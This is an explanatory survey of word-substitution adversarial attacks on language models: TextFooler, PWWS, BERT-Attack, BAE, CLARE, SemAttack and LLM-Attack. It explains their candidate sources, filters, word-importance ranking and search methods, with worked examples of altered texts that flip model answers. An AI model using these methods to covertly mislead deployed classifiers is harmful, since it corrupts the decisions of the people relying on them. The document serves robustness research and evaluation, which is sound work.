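# Word-substitution attacks on language models: how success varies by attack, task and target model

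## What a word-substitution attack is

A word-substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with similar ones until a language model gives a wrong answer about it. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) give an example in *Confidence Elicitation*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, label a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. The sentence called the film "a refreshingly serious look at young women", and the model answered positive. The attack first changed "refreshingly" to "blithely". The model still answered positive, but a score for the negative label, which the researchers computed from the model's own statements of confidence, rose from 0.13 to 0.33. When the attack then changed "look" to "heed", the score rose to 0.78 and the model answered negative.

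The altered review describes "a blithely serious heed at young women", which no native speaker would write. Formento and colleagues maintain that it still deserves its positive label. That seems debatable, since "refreshingly" expressed most of the praise and "blithely" suggests carelessness. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software library of 16 attacks from earlier work, gives a clearer example. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labeled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence but "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence.

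### The definition and the parts

Write x for the original text, x′ for the altered one, and f(x) for the answer of the target model, meaning the model whose answer the attack tries to change. The attacker starts from a text that the model gets right and wants an x′ that it gets wrong. On its own that would be trivial, because the attacker could throw the review away and write a different one. So the definition also limits how far x′ may depart from x. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced an attack named TextFooler, put it as two conditions:

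f(x′) ≠ f(x) and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Formento and colleagues set ε at 0.84 and, in their main experiments, let the attack try at most five words per text. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) caps the share of changed words instead, at 20% for film reviews and 25% for a task with much shorter sentences. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds a query budget, which limits how many times the attack may query the target model for one text. Within that budget, the attack searches for the most fluent and most similar x′ that still produces a wrong answer.

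Attacks on image classifiers can use a simpler limit, because an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small for anyone to see. Alzantot and colleagues point out that text has no equivalent, since a reader can notice any changed word and a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The limit for text therefore has to concern meaning, which is hard to measure. Jin and colleagues want people to give the altered text its original label, find its meaning unchanged, and judge it natural and grammatical. Their inequality captures only part of this. A valid adversarial example is an altered text that a human reader would still give its original label, and an x′ can meet the similarity threshold without being one.

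Morris and colleagues break every attack into four components (a goal, constraints, a transformation and a search method). A slightly finer division makes the later comparisons easier:

- The candidate set holds the replacement words that the attack may try at one position, usually synonyms or words that fit the context.
- Constraints throw out candidates that do too much damage, for example by turning a noun into a verb.
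- The order of attack determines which word goes first, often by an importance score: how much the model's confidence in the right label falls when the attacker removes or masks that word.
- The search settles what happens when one replacement is not enough, whether the attack keeps the best change so far and moves on or breeds many altered versions side by side.
- Feedback is whatever the attacker learns from the target model after each try.

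The attack on the film review depended on feedback. "Blithely" had not changed the answer, so an attacker who saw only the word "positive" would have had no reason to keep it. The attacker kept it because of the rise from 0.13 to 0.33.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with gradient access has the model's weights and can use them to estimate how a change at any position would affect the model's error. The attack in *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) follows HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack from 2018. It chooses several positions at random and, for each one, shortlists the 50 vocabulary entries with the largest estimated increase in error. The estimate doesn't favor synonyms, and Formento and colleagues note that attacks of this type tend to produce unnatural text that has drifted from the original meaning.

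With soft-label access, the attacker cannot look inside the model but sees its probability for each label, so even a failed replacement yields information. TextFooler works this way. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the final answer and cannot tell most failed replacements apart. One early method for this setting, from *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020), picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms, one after another, until the answer changes. It then restores original words for as long as the answer stays wrong.

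Researchers use the term "black box" for attackers with different amounts of information. Jin and colleagues use it for an attacker who sees the model's confidence scores. Formento and colleagues call that "grey-box" and keep "black-box" for an attacker who sees only the model's answer.

The realistic setting depends on what a company's interface returns. Guo and colleagues write that most real-world interfaces provide no confidence scores, so they build their attack for hard labels. Formento and colleagues accept the same premise, but they ask the model in plain words how confident it is and use the reply as a makeshift probability.

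### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models

The BERT model that failed on "spotless" is a fine-tuned classifier. Its developers trained it further on labeled examples of one task, and it can output only that task's labels, each with a score. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in the opening example, is a prompted model, a general language model that receives the task as an instruction and answers in text. According to *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), such models handle a wide range of tasks without specialized training.

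Besides size, fine-tuned classifiers and prompted models differ in the output they give an attacker to work with. A fine-tuned classifier computes a probability for every label, so the attacker only needs access to those probabilities. A prompted model returns text, which must first be converted into a label. Formento and colleagues, for instance, asked for 20 guesses per film review, then asked for a confidence level for each guess, and combined the guesses and confidence levels into a single score.

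A prompted model reads both an instruction and the material to judge, and an attacker could alter either. *PromptRobust* (2023), an early test of large models, altered the instructions, with the stated aim of imitating plausible user mistakes. In a human study, at least 85% of participants found the altered prompts acceptable.

Models also differ in their accuracy before an attack. Jin and colleagues measured 94.2% accuracy for fine-tuned BERT on unaltered news items from the AG News dataset. In tests by Formento and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached about 62% on AG News, and GPT-4o, a much larger model from OpenAI, reached 87 or 88%. The samples and procedures differed, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Accuracy before the attack matters because an attack can only spoil correct answers, and researchers usually report its success rate as a share of those.

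### The tasks

Sentiment classification has the longest record of any task. SST-2 consists of short passages from film reviews, while IMDB has whole reviews, which average 215 words by Jin and colleagues' count. Alzantot and colleagues attacked an IMDB review that complained of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". They replaced the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The classifier labelled the original negative with 78% confidence, but labelled the new version, which is if anything harsher, positive with 60% confidence.

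AG News is a dataset for sorting news items into four topics: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. In one example from Formento and colleagues, a news item reports that the Hollywood producer Saul Zaentz was suing the makers of *The Lord of the Rings* for $20 million in royalties. The attack replaced the headline's first word, "Producer", with "Producing", and the model's answer changed from World to Business. Business is also a reasonable topic for this story, but the dataset labels it World, so the change counts as a success for the attack.

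In an entailment task, also called natural language inference, a model must decide whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The SNLI dataset takes its sentence pairs from image captions. MNLI (MultiNLI) uses more varied text, including transcribed speech, popular fiction and government reports. In an SNLI pair from Alzantot and colleagues, the premise is "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis is "A runner wants to head for the finish line". The model classified the pair as entailment with 86% confidence. After the attack replaced "runner" with "racer" only in the hypothesis, the model classified the pair as a contradiction with 43% confidence.

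StrategyQA contains yes/no questions that require facts the question does not state. One example is "Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar?" The dataset's answer is yes, based on Genghis Khan's sixteen children and modern genetic evidence. Formento and colleagues got the opposite answer by changing "related" to "connected".

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, with four options per question. For example, a question might ask for the largest planet in the solar system. An attacker could replace "largest" with "biggest", and the attack would succeed if the model then switched from Jupiter to another option.

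### Neighboring attacks, and the history

A word-substitution attack replaces words in an ordinary question with different words to try to get a wrong answer from a model. Misspelling attacks such as DeepWordBug and TextBugger instead insert, delete or swap characters inside a word, while jailbreaks try to get a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse.

Work on these attacks effectively began in 2018, when Alzantot and colleagues attacked two small neural networks with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of altered texts and recombines the most promising ones. They changed the answer on 97% of the IMDB reviews and 70% of the SNLI pairs they tried. When 20 volunteers labeled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. A year later, TextFooler ranked words by importance instead of keeping a population, and cut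 BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT itself to propose the replacement words, which cut the accuracy to 11.4% and took 454 queries per review, compared with TextFooler's 1,134. Among gradient-guided attacks, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) groups HotFlip with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a 2023 method that used similar token swaps to steer what large models write. The definition of word substitution changed little when it was applied to large models. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) still defines the goal as a text that misleads the model and keeps its meaning, and still uses BERT to rank the candidates. The success rates did not carry over as well. Against GPT-4o, the strongest attack that Formento and colleagues tried overturned about 28% of the correct answers on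 SST-2, though it had no access to probabilities and the texts were much shorter than IMDB reviews. Researchers also continue to attack older kinds of models. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm against pre-trained classifiers, and in July 2026 Guo and colleagues tested their attack on models from BERT up to LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o.

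## Where the replacement words come from

To replace "recommend" in a film review that ends "I highly recommend it", an attacker could look the word up in a thesaurus, search for words with similar numerical representations, have a language model fill in the blank in "I highly ___ it", or ask a large model for synonyms. A candidate such as "commend" could produce a valid adversarial example. Substituting "hate" (an invented case) would probably change the classifier's answer too, but the new answer would be correct because the review's meaning would have changed. Researchers have tried all four methods, and each has different problems.

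### Dictionaries

WordNet is a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. The PWWS attack (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), which Ren and colleagues published in 2019, uses a word's WordNet synonyms from every sense as candidate replacements, without filtering them.

PWWS can change a word's meaning because it collects synonyms from every WordNet sense of the word, including senses that don't fit the context. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) give the example of "recommend", which in a film review means "express a good opinion of". WordNet's only other word for this sense is "commend", but it also lists a second sense, "push for something", with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate", so PWWS may turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it". The results are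 much stranger when several words in a sentence are replaced badly. PWWS changed the opening of one news item from "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". The new words are loosely related to the old ones, since "grant" can mean "yield" and a field of study is a bailiwick, but the new headline is incomprehensible.

To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in AG News items while attacking a BERT classifier. Only 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% were synonyms in a wrong one. (A second count in their appendix, which has a category for unrelated words, gives 16% and 73%.) The percentages are rough, because a program decided which sense each word had, and WordNet's distinctions are so fine that a "wrong" sense may make little difference to a reader. Even a synonym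 in the right sense can sound odd, as in "I highly commend it."

Zang and colleagues (2020) used a different dictionary, HowNet, which describes each sense of a word with sememes, small units of meaning such as "human" or "male". Their attack can replace one word with another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second. For example, if the dictionary described both "boy" and "lad" as human, male and young, the attack could swap them even if no thesaurus listed them as synonyms. But a short description leaves out some of a word's meaning. If the dictionary described both "apple" and "pear" only as fruit, the attack could swap those too. That would do little harm in a restaurant review, but it would make a quiz question about Isaac Newton and the apple inaccurate.

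### Word vectors and counter-fitting

TextFooler looks for its candidates among word vectors, also called embeddings. These are lists of numbers that represent words, and words with related meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

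Ordinary word vectors are a poor guide to synonyms because a program learns them from the contexts in which words appear. People write "the food was good" and "the food was bad" in similar contexts, so the vectors for "good" and "bad" can end up close together. Counter-fitting, a method from 2016, adjusts trained vectors to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart.

For example, suppose that "good" has the vector (4, 3), "great" has (1, 0) and "bad" has (3, 4). The cosine is 0.80 between "good" and "great" but 0.96 between "good" and "bad", so a search for the nearest neighbor of "good" returns "bad". Counter-fitting might move "great" to (2, 1) and "bad" to (−3, 4). The cosines then become 0.98 and 0, and the same search returns "great". Real vectors have far more than two numbers, but their cosines are calculated the same way.

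Jin and colleagues build TextFooler's candidate set as follows:

1. Find up to 50 words whose counter-fitted vectors are closest to that of the original word, and accept only those with a cosine above 0.7.
2. Drop every candidate that is a different part of speech from the original.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence and drop it if the new sentence is too dissimilar from the old one.

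Jin and colleagues chose TextFooler's limit of 50 candidates per word and its similarity floor of 0.7 by experiment. A longer list or a lower floor gives the attack more replacements to try, but the altered text strays further from the original. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues also uses counter-fitted vectors, but it takes only 8 neighbors per word and filters out awkward sentences with a language model.

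Counter-fitting seems to keep out antonyms. Chiang and Lee inspected the 30 nearest neighbors of the words replaced in several thousand news items and found almost no antonyms. But each word has a single vector, whatever sentence it appears in, so the method cannot tell one sense from another. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", for which a search of this kind might suggest replacing "poor" with "broke". Jin and colleagues found similar errors in TextFooler's output, including one where "shows" became "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another man.

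### Masked language models

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns by predicting a hidden word from the words on both sides. It seems a natural source of candidates because its predictions depend on the sentence. For the restaurant with poor service, it should rank a word like "terrible" above "broke" as a replacement for "poor".

A word can fit the sentence without meaning the same as the word it replaces. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example "the food was good". If an attacker hides "good", BERT may well predict "bad", because it is trained to predict words that are likely in that position, and nothing in the rest of the sentence shows whether the writer liked the food. This is a particularly bad replacement in a sentiment task because the altered review now deserves the opposite label.

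Li and colleagues tried to reduce the problem in BERT-Attack by leaving the original word visible. They argue that if an attacker hides "cat" in "I like the cat", "dog" is just as fluent an answer. With "cat" in view, BERT's predictions should stay closer to it. Leaving the words visible also saves computing time, because one pass through BERT gives predictions for every position in the text, whereas hiding the words one at a time would require a pass for each. The attack takes the most likely predictions at the chosen position (48 in later descriptions of the method) and removes very common words such as "the". In sentiment tasks it also removes any antonyms it finds in a dictionary.

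BERT splits rare words into pieces and makes predictions for each piece, so the attack must join the predicted pieces into words. With 48 predictions per piece, a word split into two pieces has 48² = 2,304 possible replacements. BERT-Attack keeps the combinations with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model.

Even so, Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the candidates are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. In one of their examples, BERT-Attack changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's answer switched from positive to negative. "Inordinately" means "excessively", so the substitution changes the meaning somewhat, though most readers would still take the review as praise.

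BAE, which Garg and Ramakrishnan introduced at almost the same time, does hide the word. (Chiang and Lee describe the two attacks the other way round, but the original papers contradict this.) BAE takes BERT's 50 most likely predictions, drops those that are a different part of speech, and then uses a sentence-similarity filter to catch words like "bad".

BAE can also insert words by placing a blank next to an existing word and filling it. Its four modes are to replace a word, insert one beside it, do either, or do both. Starting from "This film offers many delights and surprises", the replacement mode produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises", and the insertion mode produced "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises". Both versions changed the answer from positive to negative. TextFooler's version of the same sentence was "This flick citations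 disparate revel and surprises". BAE's sentences are clearly better English, but its success rate depends on the mode, because an attack that can add words has more freedom than one that can only swap them.

CLARE, an attack from 2021, also hides the word, but it uses DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of BERT, to fill the blank. It accepts every word with a probability above 0.005 rather than a fixed number of predictions, which gives 42 candidates on average, according to Chiang and Lee. CLARE can also insert a new word or merge two neighboring words into one. For example, it could hide "very good" in "a very good film" behind a single blank and fill it with "superb".

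### One headline, three sources

An item in AG News had the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". Chiang and Lee obtained 30 candidates for several of its words from counter-fitted vectors, from BERT with the word hidden, and from BERT with the word visible. Here is a selection from their lists:

| Original word | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
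|---|---|---|---|
| Private | personal, confidential, covert, owned, soldier | google, my, ukrainian, facebook, baltimore | personal, own, independent, billionaire, public |
| Team | group, squad, panel, machine, appliance | fund, company, helicopter, planet, charity | firm, crew, group, club, weekend |
| Sets | establishes, defines, determines, gambling, toys | google, first, announced, predicted, 3rd | establishes, announces, determines, places, draws |

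The counter-fitted neighbors are chosen without using the headline, so "private" leads to "soldier" and "sets" leads to "gambling". When the word is hidden, BERT suggests words that fit the headline but aren't synonyms, such as "company" or "charity" for "team". The best list for "sets" comes from BERT with the word left visible, but the same method suggests "public" for "private", which reverses the meaning.

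After applying all its filters, TextFooler changed this headline to "Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight". The classifier mislabeled it, which is understandable given how garbled the text is.

Chiang and Lee then sorted the 30 candidates for every word that TextFooler had replaced in their AG News sample. On average, each list contained:

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted vectors | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
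|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in a wrong sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Antonym | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

BERT proposed slightly more synonyms when the original word was left visible, as Li and colleagues had hoped, but also slightly more antonyms. Chiang and Lee regard the many remaining candidates as mostly unrelated words that no attack should use. That seems somewhat too harsh. "Second Private Team Announces Launch Date" is a good headline, although WordNet does not list "announce" as a synonym of "set", and no human raters checked the remaining candidates. Still, words like "weekend" and "appliance" suggest that a list of 30 usually contains no more than a handful of acceptable replacements.

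### SemAttack and candidates from a large model

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses context without filling in blanks. It collects up to 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of many common words and runs them through BERT, which computes a different vector for a word in each sentence. The resulting collection holds many vectors for the same word, grouped roughly by sense.

To replace "experienced" in a sentence about hiring experienced sales staff, the attack computes the word's vector in that sentence and finds the nearest vectors in the store. It keeps only words that appear among them more often than a set threshold, which removes stray matches. Here the neighbors include "skilled" and "trained". When a customer writes "You don't know what I've experienced here", they include "encountered" and "saw".

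SemAttack can combine these neighbors with WordNet synonyms and misspellings. It takes only the WordNet synonyms that share the most frequent part of speech in the set, so that a verb does not bring in a noun's synonyms. The combined candidate sets average about 12 entries per word, against 48 for BERT-Attack. Since misspellings are not word substitutions, SemAttack results that use the combined sets aren't directly comparable with those of the other attacks.

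A large language model can suggest replacement words more directly. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues asked ChatGLM-Pro, a Chinese model, for synonyms of a word in a given sentence. They asked for synonyms that would keep the sentence's meaning, syntax and grammar, ranked by how well they did so. After trying several list lengths, they settled on 15 candidates. Their attack, LLM-Attack, does not replace pronouns or the names of people, places and companies, because changing a name usually changes the facts.

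One film review in their tests said that patient viewers would "be rewarded with some fine acting". TextFooler replaced "rewarded" with "recompense" and "fine" with "wondrous", which broke the grammar. BAE produced "bad acting". LLM-Attack replaced "rewarded" with "advantaged", and both human evaluators preferred its version to the other two. That version keeps the grammar and the praise, but few people would write "be advantaged with some fine acting". Large models have improved a great deal since 2023, and a current one would presumably offer better synonyms. But better synonyms might fool the target model less often, because some of the older attacks' success came from bad ones.

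### What the filters catch

Every candidate source produces some unsuitable words, so most attacks filter the candidates before or while they query the target model. Common filters check the individual word, its part of speech, or the whole sentence.

A word-level cosine filter compares the counter-fitted vectors of the old and new words and rejects any pair whose similarity is below a fixed floor. TextFooler applies this filter when it builds its list of candidate words, but an attacker can add it to any attack. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) added a floor of 0.5 to three attacks that had none. On AG News, success rates fell from 65% to 16% for PWWS, from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack, and from 14% to 0.3% for BAE. Most of the original successes had therefore depended on at least one replacement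 below the floor.

The filter catches some kinds of bad replacement much better than others. Chiang and Lee tested how well the cosine separates right-sense synonyms from various bad replacements, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The cosine scored 0.98 against antonyms and about 0.9 against random words, but only 0.63 against synonyms in a wrong sense and 0.43, worse than guessing, against other forms of the same word. A strict minimum cosine therefore tends to keep "recommendation" and reject "commend".

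TextFooler-Adj, a stricter version of TextFooler, raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and added a grammar checker, LanguageTool, but still made ungrammatical substitutions, such as "Recall Voted" for "Recall Vote" and "world oil marketed" for "world oil market". Chiang and Lee suspected that LanguageTool was missing errors, so they took 1,039 news items in which it had found none and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported fewer than one error per item.

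A part-of-speech filter labels the original word and the candidate replacement as nouns, verbs and so on, and rejects the candidate if the labels differ. It is less reliable for words that can be more than one part of speech. Jin and colleagues report that "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle", because "biking" can be a noun.

The **sentence similarity** filter uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn the original and altered texts into one vector each, then compares the vectors by their cosine. It removes some plainly irrelevant words. When Jin and colleagues switched it off, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" in a sentence calling the faces in an animated film "very expressive". With the filter on, the replacement was "affective".

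Two texts that share most of their words get similar vectors almost regardless of what the other words are. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words in news items and measured the similarity after each replacement. Antonyms lowered it about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words left the average at roughly 0.80 or more, while the minimum that attacks require is typically around 0.85 or lower. Li and colleagues enlarged BERT-Attack's candidate sets, saw similarity fall by less than 2%, and concluded that the candidates were all reasonable. The small drop doesn't establish this, because Chiang and Lee found that similarity barely distinguishes antonyms from synonyms.

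The scores are still somewhat useful, since Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a replacement when its word cosine or sentence similarity was high. But the filters are better at removing the worst candidates than at confirming that the rest preserve the meaning.

### The same name, different settings

Many researchers run these attacks through the TextAttack library, which offers each one as a ready-made "recipe", instead of using the original code. This makes it easy to run several attacks on the same model, but the same attack name may refer to different settings.

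TextFooler's minimum word similarity is 0.7 in the original paper but 0.5 in the descriptions by Hauser and colleagues and by Chiang and Lee, who all worked with TextAttack or texts generated by it. Chiang and Lee also describe a looser part-of-speech filter, which lets verbs and nouns replace each other. BAE's sentence-similarity threshold is 0.8 in its own paper and 0.936 in both later descriptions. For BERT-Attack, Hauser and colleagues give a threshold of 0.2, whereas Chiang and Lee say it varied by dataset and reached 0.7.

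Some differences between filters are only apparent. Hauser and colleagues explain that TextFooler's official sentence threshold of 0.841 is based on the angle between two vectors and corresponds to a cosine of 0.878. Other differences are easy to miss because they concern what the filter compares. A filter may compare whole texts, which generally gives higher scores, or only the seven words on either side of the replacement. It may compare the new version with the original or with the version from the previous step, in which case several small changes can add up to a large one. The text of TextFooler's paper describes a comparison with the original, but the pseudocode compares each new version with the latest altered one.

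An attack's filters can matter more than the source of its replacement words, so they are worth checking before comparing two attacks by their published success rates. When Wang and colleagues imposed LLM-Attack's filters on the older attacks, TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews fell from 90% to 31% and BAE's from 59% to 16%, while LLM-Attack itself reached 26%. Published figures for a single attack also vary widely. Against BERT on Yelp reviews, Garg and Ramakrishnan found that BAE in its replacement mode overturned about 67% of correct answers, but Hauser and colleagues measured a success rate of only 32%. Hauser and colleagues used only reviews of fewer than 80 words and trained their own classifier, so the attack's settings may not explain the whole gap.

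The main attack families compare as follows, with the original papers' settings where these differ from later descriptions:

| Attack | Source of candidates | Filters | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms from every sense | None | Synonym in the wrong sense: "study" → "bailiwick" |
| TextFooler | Up to 50 nearest counter-fitted vectors | Word cosine above 0.7, part of speech, sentence similarity | Wrong sense or grammar: "shows" → "testify" |
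| Sememe attack | Words with matching sememes in HowNet | The sememe match itself | Words with the same coarse description: "apple" → "pear" (invented) |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's top predictions, word visible | Very common words, antonyms in sentiment tasks, sentence similarity | Fluent word with a different meaning: "highly" → "inordinately" |
| BAE | BERT's top 50 predictions, word hidden; can also insert words | Part of speech, sentence similarity of at least 0.8 | Reversed meaning: "fine" → "bad" |
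| CLARE | DistilRoBERTa predictions above 0.005 probability, word hidden; can also insert and merge | Sentence similarity of at least 0.7 | Reversed or altered meaning, as with BAE |
| SemAttack | Neighbors in BERT's sense clusters, WordNet synonyms, misspellings | Frequency among neighbors, most common part of speech | Misspellings mixed in with real substitutions |
| LLM-Attack | 15 synonyms from a large model | Word distance, part of speech, sentence similarity of at least 0.9, no names or pronouns | Right meaning but stilted wording: "rewarded" → "advantaged" |

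## How the attack picks words and searches for a combination

Once an attack has a candidate set for each word, it has to choose which words to replace and which candidates to use. Even a short text allows too many combinations to try them all, so most attacks begin by finding the words that the target model relies on most.

### Importance scores

Write P_y(x) for the probability that the model gives to the right label y for the text x. TextFooler deletes one word at a time and scores word i by how much that probability falls:

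I_i = P_y(x) − P_y(x without word i)

If a classifier assigns a review a 0.95 probability of being positive, but only 0.60 without the word "superb", then "superb" scores 0.35. Scoring a whole text takes one query per word, plus one for the original.

BERT-Attack (Li and colleagues) masks the word instead of deleting it. It also uses the model's logit, which is its raw score for a label before conversion to a probability. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared deletion with a similar method that replaces the word with an unknown-word marker, and found that the two did about equally well.

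Sometimes deleting a word changes the model's answer to another label, z. In that case Jin and colleagues add the amount that z gained:

I_i = [P_y(x) − P_y(x without word i)] + [P_z(x without word i) − P_z(x)]

With only two labels, this makes no difference to the ranking. Whatever the right label loses goes to the other one, so the extra term just doubles the score of words that were already at the top. With three labels it can matter. Suppose an entailment model starts at 0.80 for the right label. Deleting one word lowers this to 0.42 without changing the answer, for a score of 0.38. Deleting another lowers it only to 0.45, but "contradiction" rises from 0.10 to 0.50 and becomes the answer. That word scores 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.75 and goes first. (These probabilities are invented.)

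An important word may have no useful replacement, so PWWS ranks words by multiplying two numbers. Yoo and colleagues describe the first as the fall in probability when the unknown-word marker replaces the word, and the second as the largest fall that any of the word's candidate replacements causes. The attack therefore has to try every candidate for every word before it can finish the ranking.

### A five-word example

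For example, a classifier might label the sentence "The acting was consistently superb" positive with a probability of 0.95. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Importance score |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.40 | 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 |
| consistently | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| acting | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| was | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| The | 0.94 | 0.01 |

TextFooler skips very common words such as "the" and "was", which leaves three words to attack, starting with "superb". Suppose the candidate replacements are "wonderful", "splendid" and "sterling", and they lower the probability of a positive answer to 0.96, 0.90 and 0.64. All three are above 0.50, so the answer stays positive. The attack keeps "sterling", which lowered the probability the most, and moves on to "consistently".

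With "sterling" in place, the attack tries "constantly" (0.55), "steadily" (0.41) and "uniformly" (0.47). The last two change the answer to negative. TextFooler chooses whichever of them keeps the sentence more similar to the original, even if the other lowers the probability further. If that is "uniformly", the result is "The acting was uniformly sterling", which is still praise. BERT-Attack would have stopped at "steadily" because it accepts the first candidate that changes the answer.

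TextFooler used 12 queries here: one for the original, five for the deletions and six for the candidates. If "wonderful" had been the only candidate for "superb", TextFooler would still have tried replacing "superb" first and gained nothing. PWWS would have ranked "superb" last, since "wonderful" makes the classifier more confident.

### How much the ranking helps

Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by having TextFooler choose words at random while still changing the same share of each text. On MR, a dataset of one-sentence film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 68.3% with random words and 11.5% with ranked ones. On SNLI the figures were 59.2% and 4.0%. *Breaking BERT* (2021) reports a similar effect in named entity recognition, where a model marks the names in a text. An attack on the words around the names succeeded 37.3% of the time with ranking and 9.5% without it.

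In tests on Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues found that ranking the words made much less difference. With candidates from counter-fitted vectors, their attack succeeded against BERT 33.7% of the time when it ranked words by deletion and 29.9% when it tried them in random order. The two methods succeeded almost equally often with WordNet candidates, but with HowNet candidates ranking succeeded 91.9% of the time and random order 72.3%. These results probably differ from TextFooler's because Yoo and colleagues let the attack continue until it had tried every word. A random order eventually reaches the important words, but it changes more of the text first (8.2% of the words in successful attacks with counter-fitted candidates, compared with 6.9% for ranking). Random order also needed only 61 queries per success, compared with 189 for ranking, because it used none to score words.

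The order also matters against larger models. *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) ran BERT-Attack on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned for sentiment. Random order lowered the success rate from 84.2% to 75.3% and raised the share of changed words from 9.9% to 18.4%.

### Why the attack has to search

If each of a text's n positions can hold the original word or one of k candidates, there are (k + 1)^n possible versions, including the original. The five-word sentence with three candidates per word has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. A 20-word review with ten candidates per word has 11²⁰, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰, which would take 21 billion years to test at a thousand queries per second.

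Replacements interact, so an attacker can't simply measure each one separately and combine the best. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, give an example from an IMDB classifier. One replacement raised the probability of the wrong label by 2.9 millionths on its own, but by 4.8 millionths once "cinema" had replaced another word. Of the 300 texts they checked, only one showed diminishing returns, meaning that a replacement never adds more after other replacements than before them. They also show that the search belongs to a class of problems that is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

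Attackers therefore use search methods that look at a small part of the space and may miss the best text. The methods differ in what they keep from one step to the next:

| Search method | What it keeps between steps | How the number of queries grows |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy search | One text and a fixed order of words | n × k |
| Full greedy search | One text | n² × k |
| Beam search | The b best texts | b × n² × k |
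| Genetic algorithm | A population of p texts | rounds × p × k |
| Particle swarm | p texts, the best version of each so far, and the best of all | rounds × p × n × k |
| Local search | One text, in which it can still change or undo any replacement | steps × n × k |

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS all use ranked greedy search, which needs few queries to the target model because it visits each word once, in a fixed order. Full greedy search has no fixed order and tries every candidate at every remaining position before each change.

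In the five-word example, the attack discarded "splendid" as soon as "sterling" did better. If "splendid" had worked better in combination with some replacement for "acting", a greedy search would have missed that combination. Beam search could have kept both versions and tried further substitutions in each.

The genetic algorithm keeps a larger and more varied set of texts. In the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, it kept 60 texts and ran for up to 20 rounds. In each round, it recombined texts, then replaced a random word in each new text with the best candidate. Particle swarm optimization, which Zang and colleagues used with their sememe candidates, also keeps 60 texts. It mixes each text with the best version of that text so far and with the best text in the whole swarm.

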